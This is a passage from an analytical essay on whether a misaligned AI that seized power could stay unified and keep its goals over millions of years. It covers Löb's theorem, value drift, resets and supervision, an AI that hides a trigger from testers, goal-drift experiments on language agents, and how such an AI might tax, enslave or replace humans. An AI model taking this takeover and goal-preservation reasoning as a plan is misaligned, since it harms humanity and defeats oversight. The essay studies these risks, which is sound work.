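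### What Löb's theorem shows

Tivy's last premise comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for proving statements. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, can express statements about its own proofs, such as "there is a proof of *X*". Löb's theorem shows that it can prove "if there is a proof of *X*, then *X* is true" only when it can already prove *X* itself. So unless Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and proves everything, it can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

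An AI that acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe would have trouble handing over to a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it must prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. But both use the same formal system, so by Löb's theorem it can prove this about a particular action only if it can already prove that action safe. That makes the handover almost pointless, since a successor is useful mainly for decisions that the AI can't yet make. The AI could approve a successor that used a weaker system, but that successor could approve only one with a still weaker system, and so on.

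In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the "Löbian obstacle". A tiling agent approves building agents very like itself, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways around the obstacle in simple settings where nothing happens by chance, including some where the agent doesn't know everything about its environment. They regarded the puzzle as only partly solved, and their extension to probabilities was crude.

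Later work produced simpler examples. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a game in which a program wins or loses partly through the successors it accepts. The program accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor can't lose in fewer steps than the program itself. It can easily prove this of an exact copy, because nothing can lose sooner than itself. The rule is also safe if the proofs are sound, and the program never has to prove that its own reasoning is always correct. If it accepted a successor that lost after nine steps, the program itself would lose after ten, but the proof had ruled out the successor losing sooner.

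Tivy draws a much larger conclusion from theorems of this kind. He considers two AIs that can read each other's source code and try to prove that the other will cooperate, and says that such schemes run into the problems of self-reference. In this case, however, Löb's theorem helps. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, they cooperate rather than wait forever for each other. Their design guarantees that if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will. Löb's theorem covers statements of this form and implies that such a proof exists, so each FairBot can find one.

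FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided arithmetic is sound. It can also cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages. A simpler program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against a copy whose code had been edited even slightly. Barasz and colleagues warn that a world of such programs would resemble a war between incompatible cliques. A lone AI whose instances received updates at different times would need a rule more like FairBot's for those instances to cooperate.

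These programs are idealised. Each has the other's exact code and may have to search through an enormous number of proofs. Nobody can prove comparable facts about a large neural network by reading its billions of numbers. Tivy is right that the search for an AI with provably stable goals and unity fell far short of its aims.

But an agent could remain unified without a proof. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, yet mathematicians have used it for over a century without finding a contradiction. Engineers rely on aeroplanes because of tests and experience, and an AI could trust its copies for similar reasons. Löb's theorem also applies as much to one small program deciding whether to trust itself tomorrow as to a large agent or one with many parts. If it implied that agents must break up, it would imply this about the small program too. At most, the theorem rules out one kind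 of certainty, and step 4 doesn't require certainty.

### One goal across the galaxy

Distance is a harder problem for unity than specialisation is, because no technology can remove it. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so sending a question from one side to the other and getting an answer can take some 200,000 years. A colony on the far side would have to make its own decisions about almost everything.

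Shared goals prevent conflicts of interest between distant colonies, but a colony can still be unaware of what the others are doing. How much this matters depends on the goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible needs little coordination, since each colony can turn the nearest planets into paperclips without consulting the others. If it wants exactly a trillion paperclips, every colony has to know how many the others have made.

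*AGI and Lock-in* favours a central source that interprets the goal for everyone, as far as the speed of light allows, because separate interpretations might slowly diverge and lead to conflict. For more distant colonies, Finnveden and colleagues propose rules fixed in advance. Every expedition would leave with the same goal and the same perfectly preserved procedure for settling differences, which two colonies would apply if they later met and had developed different ways of working.

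For example, two expeditions might reach the same star and want to build incompatible factories there. A rule could give the star to whichever arrived first. Nobody can foresee every dispute, so the colonies would also need a general rule, such as starting a fresh copy of the original AI, presenting it with both cases and accepting its decision. They would have to agree on the evidence, and each would have to believe that the other hadn't altered the copy. Such rules can settle honest disagreements, but they can't bind a colony that no longer wants to follow them.

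It isn't obvious whether such colonies would be one singleton, several or none. Bostrom allows several singletons only if they are out of causal contact, and colonies in one galaxy can still send signals and ships to one another. If two colonies were in different galaxies that the expansion of the universe had permanently separated, they would be two singletons, even if they had identical goals.

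A single galaxy can contain at most one singleton. There is none if each of the AI's colonies makes its own final decisions and could defend itself against the others. An independent Mars would prevent a world state from being a singleton for the same reason. The argument for treating the colonies as a singleton is that they follow a single procedure that overrides their local decisions. The original AI could have made the highest-level decisions once, before the ships left, just as a parliament doesn't have to meet every time a judge applies its laws. Bostrom's moral code would likewise coordinate its followers without a central ruler.

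I think the colonies are one singleton if the rules would settle any serious dispute between them and the other colonies could stop any that broke the rules. The second condition is harder to meet. If a colony rebelled on the far side of the galaxy, the founders would learn of it 100,000 years later, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another million years to get there. But colonies ten light years from the rebel would know within ten years and could arrive a century later. Several dozen stars lie within 15 light years of the Sun, so in a similar region a rebel with the resources of one star might face dozens of loyal neighbours. The neighbours might still lose if defence in space is much easier than attack.

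An AI could avoid most of this by staying small. Finnveden and colleagues note that a civilisation that only wants to outlast the Earth could settle a few nearby solar systems, where messages take a few years. One that wants as many resources as possible would give up most of them by staying small, so it would have to send out colonies it could never directly control. These would remain united only if almost all of them kept the goal they left with.

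## Would it keep the same goals?

A united AI could still change its goals, but step 5 of the argument is the claim that it wouldn't. An AI with a final goal has a reason to protect it. For example, if an AI that makes paperclips expects to care only about theorems next year, it can expect to stop making them. But having a reason to keep a goal doesn't ensure that the AI will keep it, just as many people fail to keep resolutions they want to keep.

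Value drift is an unintended change in an agent's final goals over time. In an AI, it could start with a copying error, which alters the stored program, or with learning, which alters the AI even when its computers work perfectly. Engineers know how to deal with copying errors, but they have no equally reliable protection against drift caused by learning.

### Copying errors

A computer stores a program as discrete digits, so a copy of a copy can be identical to the original. A digit occasionally flips, but comparing copies can reveal the mistake. Suppose the AI keeps five copies of the program that contains its goals, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of going wrong. Once a year, the AI compares them and replaces any copy that differs from the majority. This protection can fail only if at least three copies go wrong in the same year. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of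 five, and the chance that any particular three all go wrong is 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance that a majority goes wrong in a given year is therefore about one in 100,000.

That would still mean about ten failures in a million years. With eleven copies, the chance falls to about one in 2.3 billion per year, or one in 2,300 over a million years. But the AI has to compare the copies regularly. If it didn't for 69 years, each copy would have an even chance of having gone wrong, and there would be an even chance that most of them had.

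Repetition also protects calculations from errors. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how to split a long calculation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass the most common answer to the next part. The number of machines needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles it.

All this assumes the errors are independent. Suppose the machines share a design fault that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing the same error in every copy. The total yearly risk is then about a hundred times higher than before, and a thousand extra copies wouldn't reduce it. Finnveden and colleagues think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults, but not for events like a meteor hitting a computer. Keeping copies far apart protects against the meteor, but not against a fault that was already in the program when the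 AI first copied it.

Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, expects digital storage to make an AI's rule steadier than any human regime. The North Korean regime tried to stay the same from one leader to the next, but each new leader differed in personality, health and competence. The group suggests that people could disrupt an AI's rule by adding random noise to its weights, the numbers that make up a neural network. They could also build regular restarts into its design, although an AI that could modify its own design might remove them. If the AI ruled alone, nobody would be able to try either method.

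### How learning can change a goal

Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but it doesn't prevent a correctly running program from learning something that changes the AI's goals.

An AI that ran a planet would have to keep learning about new machines, places and problems. Whether this could change its goal depends on how the goal is stored. If the goal is in a separate file that the rest of the program consults, the AI can keep learning without changing it. Human values seem instead to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so a new experience can change them too. Today's neural networks don't keep their goals in a separate file either.

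*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that values are mostly implicit and that no single utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, can capture them. In living things, the mechanisms that distinguish good from bad evolved at different times and respond to different situations. If an advanced AI's values are similarly complicated, they may not exist in a form that it could save to a separate file.

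Some things that change people's goals would probably not affect an AI. Finnveden and colleagues mention hunger, ageing and social pressure, which may alter our goals because those changes helped our ancestors reproduce. Developers would have no obvious reason to build the same responses into an AI. But people also change their goals when they hear a new argument or learn a new fact, and any agent that learns might do the same.

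An AI's goal can also appear to change when only its surroundings have. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) describes an AI that researchers trained to open chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, and there were always more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. The AI itself had not changed, but nobody could have told from its earlier behaviour whether its goal was to open chests or collect keys.

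Victory would change a lone AI's surroundings far more than that. It would always have lived among humans and rivals, and might now have neither. An AI that wants people to approve of its work and one that cares about the work itself may act alike for years, but they would act differently once the people were gone. Step 5 depends on the goals that guide the AI in this new world, and even the AI might not know in advance what they are.

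### When a goal's concepts lose their meaning

The mathematical AI's goal refers to a problem, and the paperclip maker's refers to paperclips. Each goal makes sense only within the AI's ontology, which is its model of what exists, and learning can lead the AI to replace that model. If the new model lacks the things the goal refers to, the AI can't tell which outcomes are better until it has translated the goal. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

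One of de Blanc's examples is an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms. Then it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description at all. The agent has to work out what its goal now requires.

A smaller example shows how a translation might work. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's method looks for maps between the old and new models, one in each direction, that let each model predict as accurately as possible what would happen in the other. The value of a new square is then the average value of the old squares it corresponds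 to, weighted by the probabilities in the map.

A computer search found a map that matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The map matches the middle square of the five about half to the old second square and half to the old third. If the agent's goal had instead been to stand on the second square from the left, the new second square would be worth 1 and the middle square about 0.5, and it isn't obvious that this is what the old goal meant.

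De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for simple models with a fixed list of states, and the calculation becomes impractical when the model is large. An agent could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as the number that arrives in a reward channel, because new physics wouldn't change what counts as an input. De Blanc dislikes this solution because designers care about the world, and the agent might manipulate the signal instead of improving the world. A misaligned AI might have such a goal anyway, and it would be one of the easier goals to keep.

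Many goals may be easy to translate into a new model of the world. People still wanted gold after chemists redefined it as the element with 79 protons, since nearly everything they had called gold still counted. A new model has to explain the same observations as the old one, which limits how different the two can be. Translation is harder in cases the old concept never had to cover. An AI whose goal is to have as many living humans as possible would have to decide whether a human mind copied into a computer counts as a living human. A planet could hold far more copied minds than biological humans, so the answer would determine what the AI built, and two copies of the AI that answered differently might come into conflict.

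### Resets, supervision, tests and halted inquiry

*AGI and Lock-in* discusses how an institution made of AIs could keep its goals even if individual AIs drift. The simplest remedy is to reset them frequently, as with Shulman's short-lived copies. Suppose a day's experience has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing an AI's goals. An AI that works for ten years without a reset has about a 31 per cent chance of drifting. If the institution resets it every week, the chance that it has drifted by the end of any given week is 0.07 per cent.

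Some jobs need too much accumulated knowledge for the AI to be reset often. In those jobs, copies that have changed less can supervise. For the hardest decisions, the institution could run a fresh copy of the original AI and ask it to judge. Forethought compares this to a Supreme Court that could bring back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the Constitution meant.

The original would still have to learn enough to understand the question. After a million years that could be a great deal, and what it is told first might affect its answer. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest starting many copies and giving each the facts and arguments in a different order. If the copies disagree, the order has influenced them in a way they would probably reject. Another warning sign is if a less informed copy hears a fair summary of what a better informed copy now wants and is sure that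 the better informed copy has broken a rule they once shared.

A majority vote can remove random drift, just as it removes random copying errors. In both cases, it fails when most copies change in the same way. If one argument persuades every copy that hears it, those copies will all vote for the new goal.

The institution could test for such weaknesses in advance by placing an AI in thousands of simulated emergencies and checking whether it stays loyal. Since the testers are copies at least as capable as the AI they are testing, they should notice any clue that would give the test away. But some situations are impractical to simulate, such as one that unfolds over many years. Others are easy for the AI to recognise but hard for the testers to fake. For example, an AI could behave well until somebody shows it the factors of a particular enormous number that the testers can't factor. Finnveden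 and colleagues would supervise the AI whenever such an input appeared, or inspect its internal workings for the hidden intention.

Finally, the institution could keep its AIs from thinking about dangerous ideas. If some argument regularly corrupts the AIs that study it, weak AIs could learn to recognise the argument and keep it away from the others. A more cautious institution could stop all philosophy, and an extreme one could also halt technological development, so that its AIs never met a question they hadn't already considered. Even an incoherent set of values could last a long time if nobody examined it. But an institution that halted development too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun destroyed it.

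These remedies can prevent any change of goal, including changes the agent would welcome. An AI might want to improve its goals by reflection and end up with very different ones. This wouldn't be value drift, since the AI intended to let reflection guide it, but it would still make step 5 false. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that all institutions willing to do enough philosophy might eventually behave in much the same way, for instance because they would discover the same moral facts. In that case, only institutions that refused to investigate could keep a goal that conflicted with the conclusion the others reached.

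Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing information and preventing outside disruption solid. They are somewhat less certain about giving AIs the intended goals and preventing drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have found every possible source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal sources of drift it wanted to. They are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because a stagnant civilisation could last that long. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

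### How much do today's agents drift?

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents keep to the goals in their instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. Each model was given one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then came under pressure from colleagues' messages and news reports to pursue a conflicting goal, such as profit, but was never ordered to switch. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget invested in companies that fitted the original goal, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent would give a score of 0.2.

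All four models drifted to some extent. The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain instruction to maximise profit. A more forceful instruction reduced drift significantly. With it, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments).

Arike and colleagues also told the models to pursue a different goal for a while as a means to the main one, and then to switch back. The longer the models had pursued the instrumental goal, the more they drifted from the main one. This is an early sign of what could happen to a lone AI, which might spend years gaining power in order to prove theorems and come to want power for its own sake.

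Newer models did much better in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found practically no drift over 30 quarters in any model except GPT-4o mini, the oldest they tested. They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and had each of the other models take over its portfolio and message history. Several continued in the wrong direction. Some models stated the correct goal but still failed to pursue it fully. In another test, these models put new money into the right companies but didn't sell their existing holdings in the wrong ones. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

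A model's own past can have the same effect. After 15 quarters, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the instructions with its opposite, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal. If a reset restored an AI's program but let it read its predecessor's records, much of the drift might therefore return.

An AI can also drift more easily towards values it already prefers. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule to follow over 12 programming tasks and filled the code with comments that argued against it. GPT-5 mini at first obeyed a rule that put speed ahead of security checks, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. It drifted far less when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, apparently because its training had given it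 a preference for security. The pattern wasn't universal, since Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from protecting users' privacy.

In all these experiments, a "goal" is an instruction and the model's weights stay fixed. A model that abandons an instruction in favour of a preference from its training hasn't changed its final goals, and that preference may be one of them. The results are therefore stronger evidence about whether models keep following instructions than about step 5. The models tested are also older than the leading ones of late 2026, and models drifted less in the second study than in the first.

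Experiments on agents that modify themselves are closer to the lone AI's situation. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents often lose old abilities when they acquire new ones, whether they change their models, memories, tools or ways of working. Limiting harmful changes substantially reduced the loss. The agents lost skills, but goals might erode in a similar way if an AI's weights mix the two together. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another way an agent's behaviour can shift, in which it repeatedly summarises its memories, losing details each time and building up biases.

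Developers already use a simple form of supervision against drift. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the working models stay frozen while a separately trained agent monitors them and corrects them when they drift from the task. A lone AI could do the same on a larger scale, but it would have to be sure of the supervisor's goals.

### An AI whose own alignment failed

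The remedies in *AGI and Lock-in* are for institutions that already know how to give AIs the goals they intend. We can't safely assume that they would also work for a lone misaligned AI, because its makers failed to give it the goals they intended, which is evidence that this ability can't be taken for granted.

The strength of this evidence depends on why the makers failed. If they skipped tests because they were racing a competitor, a lone AI could succeed by taking its time. If they failed because nobody can work out a large neural network's goals, the AI might be equally unable to work out its successors' goals, or even its own.

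The AI only has to preserve a goal it already has, which is easier in one important respect than putting a chosen goal into a new mind, as its makers had to do. It doesn't need to be able to describe the goal, because it can store a copy of itself that contains the goal exactly, however complicated the goal is. Its makers couldn't do the same, because humans can't yet give an AI a working copy of a human mind to consult.

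But a stored copy is a good guide only if it gives consistent answers. An institution could spend decades designing an AI for this purpose, and choose one that is easy to inspect and gives the same verdict whatever order it receives the facts in. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably develop AIs that are transparent enough to check, partly because it could select them for transparency. A lone AI has whatever mind its training produced, and nobody selected it for transparency. It may want different things in different moods or situations, and copies that have read the same files in different orders may disagree about what their goal requires.

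The transfer problem is therefore worst for an AI that has to change a lot. An AI that makes itself much more intelligent has to create a mind it can't fully test, while one that only needs to run the same machines for a million years can rely on stored copies and frequent resets.

### Would it build a stronger successor?

The If Anyone Builds It piece *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib, a law professor, argues that most such AIs would have good reason not to, because a stronger successor with different goals would threaten the AI that built it, just as a misaligned AI threatens humans.

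Giving the successor the same training doesn't remove the danger. In Salib's example, people reward an AI for making paperclips, and it learns to value bending metal into the right shape. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster and learns to value casting. It does better under the rewards because it makes more paperclips, but it is a disaster by the first AI's values because it diverts metal from bending.

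An AI might avoid this if it could find its real goal among its billions of weights and transfer it directly, but nobody knows how to do that. The same problem arises if the AI retrains itself instead of building a separate successor. An AI that prefers bending has no reason to retrain itself into one that prefers casting.

How an AI responds to this risk depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself and solving alignment. Salib expects them to come in that order, because most people can understand the risk, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody had solved alignment when Salib wrote. If so, an AI of roughly human ability would see the danger and stop improving itself until it had solved alignment. AI progress would level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories,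 but people decide that it should, so this doesn't show what an AI would choose for itself.

Rivals could force an AI to take the risk. If it expects a competitor to destroy it next year, a successor with a 10 per cent chance of having the wrong goals may seem worth building. Salib thinks AIs might be able to agree to avoid such a race. Once an AI has won, it has no rivals to race and so has more reason to be cautious. But its goals might already have drifted by then, in which case it would protect the changed goals.

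Salib's argument is usually given as a reason to doubt that an AI could become powerful enough to take over. If an AI has already taken over, the argument supports step 5, because an AI that is afraid to change its goals will take care to keep them.

A cautious AI could still grow without building a new kind of mind. It could copy itself, and the copies would have the same goals unless those goals were agent-relative. Salib expects agent-relative goals to be common, because training usually rewards an AI only for what it does itself. The AI could also run on faster hardware. Salib considers this fairly safe but warns that even a human mind, if sped up greatly, might develop new priorities because the world would seem to move so slowly.

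The AI could also gamble with its goal. Suppose a successor would make twice as many paperclips, but has a 10 per cent chance of abandoning the goal and making none. The expected output is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times the present output, so an AI that simply maximises expected paperclips would build it. After ten such successors, each built by the last, the expected output is about 357 times the original, but the chance that the goal has survived is only 35 per cent. So an AI can have a reason to protect its goal and still take risks that will probably destroy that goal.

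Waiting will usually be better than taking the risk now. If a thousand years of research would reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and the AI's project will last a billion years, the delay uses only about a millionth of the available time. Greater intelligence may also stop bringing gains. Once the AI controls all the metal it can reach and wastes almost none, a cleverer successor can't double the number of paperclips.

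If the research never succeeds, the AI can stagnate and could stay in power with agents of about human ability. It would give up whatever a greater intelligence could have achieved, and it would be less prepared for a surprise such as an alien fleet. But if it already had the technology to survive and to reach other stars, it could keep its goals without ever solving the alignment problem that its makers failed to solve.

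### How long could a goal last?

Even a small yearly risk of goal drift becomes large over a long enough time. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 per year, the AI would have only even odds of keeping its goals for about 7,000 years. For even odds over a million years, the yearly risk would have to be no more than about 7 in 10 million. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real risk. They assume that the risk is the same every year and leave out the chance that something else ends the AI's rule.

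The risk could fall over time, because an AI could use its first years in power to study its own workings, remove weaknesses and improve its tests. Suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent per year, and *t* is the number of years since then. The table shows the chance that the AI still has its original goals if the risk stays constant, falls in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*/20), or falls in proportion to the square of that fraction.

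| Years | Risk stays at 1% | Risk falls as 1/(1 + *t*/20) | Risk falls as 1/(1 + *t*/20)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 37% | 70% | 85% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 29% | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 11% | 82% |
| For ever | 0 | 0 | 82% |

After twenty years, the risk has halved in the third column and fallen to a quarter in the fourth. This modest difference determines whether the goals can last for ever. In the third column, the yearly risks become tiny, but their total grows without limit, so the AI eventually loses its goals. In the fourth, the total never exceeds 0.2, so the chance of never drifting is *e*^(−0.2), or about 82 per cent.

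In the Forethought essay, the philosopher William MacAskill calls the favourable case "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that can probably stay in power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40, so it doesn't need to know at the start how to last a million years.

To reach escape velocity, a ruler has to make each period safer as well as longer. If each period is twice as long as the one before but has the same 10 per cent chance of failure, the government needs 17 periods to reach a million years and has only a 17 per cent chance of surviving them all. If the chance of failure also halves each time, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent and so on, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

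A lone AI could probably keep reducing the risk from dangers it knows about, because its tests would improve and it would meet fewer new situations as it finished exploring its surroundings and inventing useful machines. Unknown dangers are harder to reduce. If an undetected weakness adds a constant risk of one in a million per year, the 82 per cent chance of lasting a million years falls to about 30 per cent, and the chance of lasting for ever falls to zero. Unnoticed drift may also be impossible to reverse, because the AI would protect its new goals as carefully as the old ones.

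In the table's most favourable case, half of the AI's total risk of losing its goals comes in the first twenty years, when it has just taken control and understands itself least. It would avoid much of that risk by waiting before making any large change to itself. If it hurried to become more intelligent, it might lose its goals almost as soon as it was free to pursue them.

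## What would follow for the long-run future

Step 6 of the argument is that the lone AI's goals would determine the long-run future and make it worse. If the AI stays in power, stays united and keeps its goals, those goals will shape what happens. How bad this would be depends on the AI's goals and on what would have happened without it.

### Why nobody could correct it

When one state among many goes bad, competitors can overtake it, its people can leave, and better societies can serve as a model. Bostrom adds that other states may intervene and that foreign science and technology may filter in. East Germany experienced most of these. West Germany's economy outgrew East Germany's, nearly three million people left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who stayed could see another way of life on West German television. Intervention is rarer, but a Vietnamese invasion ended Khmer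 Rouge rule in Cambodia in 1979.

If a misaligned AI became a singleton, there would be no neighbouring society to challenge it or take in emigrants. Humans living under it could still make discoveries and read about better societies of the past, but they couldn't use what they learned to overthrow it.

Forethought's essay mentions that rulers die, which is a corrective even when a state has no neighbours. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors ordered the release of over a million prisoners. An AI doesn't age, and its subjects might not even want to be rid of it, because a ruler that can design new minds can make them sincerely loyal.

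An AI singleton whose goal was to make paperclips would still correct many of its own mistakes. If an economic plan produced too few paperclips, it would look for a better one. But it would have no reason to stop making paperclips, because it wouldn't see that goal as a mistake. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could guard against stagnation by keeping a variety of societies within it. A paperclip maker might run a variety of factories for the same reason, but all of them would still make paperclips.

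### How much is at stake

*Superintelligence 8* converts Bostrom's figure of at least 10^85 computations into 10^58 human lives, lived by minds running on computers. By comparison, about 10^11 people have ever been born. The conversion allows 10^27 computations per life, enough to run a mind for a century at about 3 × 10^17 computations per second. If a human mind needs only 10^15 per second, the same resources would support about 300 times as many lives.

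This figure is an estimate of how many lives the universe could hold, and nobody knows how much of that capacity humans would use. It assumes that a civilisation spreads through much of the accessible universe and finds it unoccupied. For the lives to matter, the minds on the computers must also be conscious. Even then, the figure is important only to those who think that creating happy people makes the world better. For someone who cares only about people who already exist, about eight billion lives are at stake. The same computers could also run miserable minds, so the figure is also a measure of how bad the future could be.

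### What different goals would lead to

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) distinguishes open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. A paperclip maker with an open-ended goal and no preference for earlier paperclips over later ones would try to use every galaxy it could reach. The Earth has about 1/330,000 of the Sun's mass, and the Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in our galaxy, so our planet would be a negligible part of the AI's material. This wouldn't protect the people living here, because the AI would still dismantle the Earth if doing so increased the total number of paperclips even slightly.

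If an impatient AI cared 1 per cent less about paperclips for each year it had to wait, it would value a paperclip made in 10,000 years at about 10^-44 of one made today. It would have almost no interest in distant stars, but it would be in more of a hurry than a patient AI to use up the Earth.

An AI with a modest goal might do much less damage. If it stopped once it achieved that goal, like the mathematical AI that found its solution, any survivors could start again. Its goal wouldn't determine the long-run future, and step 6 would be false.

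If there were no survivors, another civilisation might eventually take our place. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived, since the Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If none did, he thinks there is still about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos. If both chances are 50 per cent, the overall chance of a replacement is 75 per cent. But he warns that whatever ended intelligent life here might also make the Earth much less habitable.

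An AI might also give human welfare a small weight. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so the AI would give up very little by leaving us our sunlight. If that were all it lost, it would spare us even if it cared about our survival only a billionth as much as about everything else it could do with the Sun's energy. But the risk from the humans it spared may matter more. A one-in-a-million chance that they would build a rival and ruin its plans would be an expected loss about two thousand times as large as the loss of sunlight. The AI might also protect humans in a way they would hate, such as keeping them unconscious in sealed containers.

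An AI that cared slightly about the people alive today could give them good lives instead of killing them. But someone who counts the 10^58 possible lives would consider this AI almost as bad as the paperclip maker, because humans would get practically none of the universe in either case.

The worst outcomes involve suffering. An AI's goal might require it, for instance if the goal was to study how people behave under extreme stress. Suffering could also be a by-product. Pain evolved because it guides animals' behaviour, and an AI might give its worker programs something similar if that made them more efficient. Humans evolved empathy in groups whose members needed one another, but an AI with no equals may have no empathy to restrain it. Nobody knows how simple a program can be and still suffer, so it is hard to say how likely such suffering is.

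Even a mostly happy civilisation could be bad on balance. MacAskill tentatively gives suffering about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. With a weight of four, a civilisation of equally intense lives would be bad on balance if more than 20 per cent of them were miserable. With a weight of ten, the threshold would be about 9 per cent.

### When an AI would keep humans for its own benefit

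An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep them because they were useful. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI that wants zinc for its paperclips and gets it from humans who can't resist or escape. It can take everything this year, which would leave people little reason to produce more, or tax them lightly enough that they keep working.

Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything in the first year, *s* what it gets in each later year if it does so, and *T* what it gets every year from taxes. If it values next year's zinc at a fraction *δ* of this year's, it prefers to tax when

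*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, if *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, the AI will tax when *δ* is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and so to rule as a "rational autocrat". It might even limit its own power to raise taxes, since people invest more when they can expect to keep some of the proceeds. Thompson also warns that building AIs to care only about the short term, a proposed safety measure, could make a powerful AI more predatory.

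The model assumes that human output is worth having and leaves out the option of replacing humans altogether. Suppose the AI could spend a year clearing the land and then get 60 units a year from machines. The table compares the three policies for an impatient AI and a patient one.

| | First year | Each later year | Total value if *δ* = 0.5 | Total value if *δ* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
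| Take everything | 100 | 10 | 110 | 190 |
| Tax | 40 | 40 | 80 | 400 |
| Replace humans | 0 | 60 | 60 | 540 |

If the AI has only the first two options, humans are safer when it is more patient. But once machines can use the land better than humans can, a more patient AI is more willing to accept the losses involved in replacing humans.

Thompson argues that human labour would stay valuable because of comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better at every task, it could leave mining to humans and use its own computing power for harder problems. But humans need land, food and energy, and their work might not be worth the cost of providing them. Horses could still pull ploughs when their work stopped being worth the cost of keeping them, and the number of horses and mules on American farms and in cities fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

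Thompson's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that still depends on human labour. Even then, it shows only that the AI would keep people alive and productive. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave them, but expects a patient owner to provide food, healthcare and education where these raise output, and to avoid torture where it lowers output. Slave-owners in the American South also wanted high output, and they whipped people to make them work harder.

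Thompson also considers an AI that gets only one chance to take from humans. People could produce just enough to live on and demand payment in advance for anything more, since the AI can't steal what doesn't exist yet. A patient enough AI would pay. An AI that is self-sufficient and indifferent to human goods is harder to bargain with. Thompson suggests that people could bribe it to do less harm, but they would have to offer something it wanted and couldn't take.

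### What would have happened otherwise?

An AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation. MacAskill points out that this changes the case for calling a takeover bad in the long run, because we have to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. If an asteroid left the universe empty, we would only need to think that civilisation is better than nothing to call that a loss.

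MacAskill suspects that most readers will make this judgement. But many of the people he is answering also think it is hopeless to try to predict whether the long-run future would be better under American or Chinese dominance. He sees no strong reason to be confident about one comparison and not the other. They could reply that any two human futures are more alike than either is to an AI's, but he answers that human futures probably still vary dramatically in value.

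The loss from a takeover depends on how the AI's civilisation compares with the one humans would otherwise build. He suggests that the future humans should expect if they survive is less than 10 per cent as good as the best they could feasibly achieve. Elsewhere in the series he treats a takeover as leading to a future of roughly zero value. If the best feasible future is worth 100, the loss is then at most 10. If the AI's civilisation were worth 4 and ours 10, the loss would be 6.

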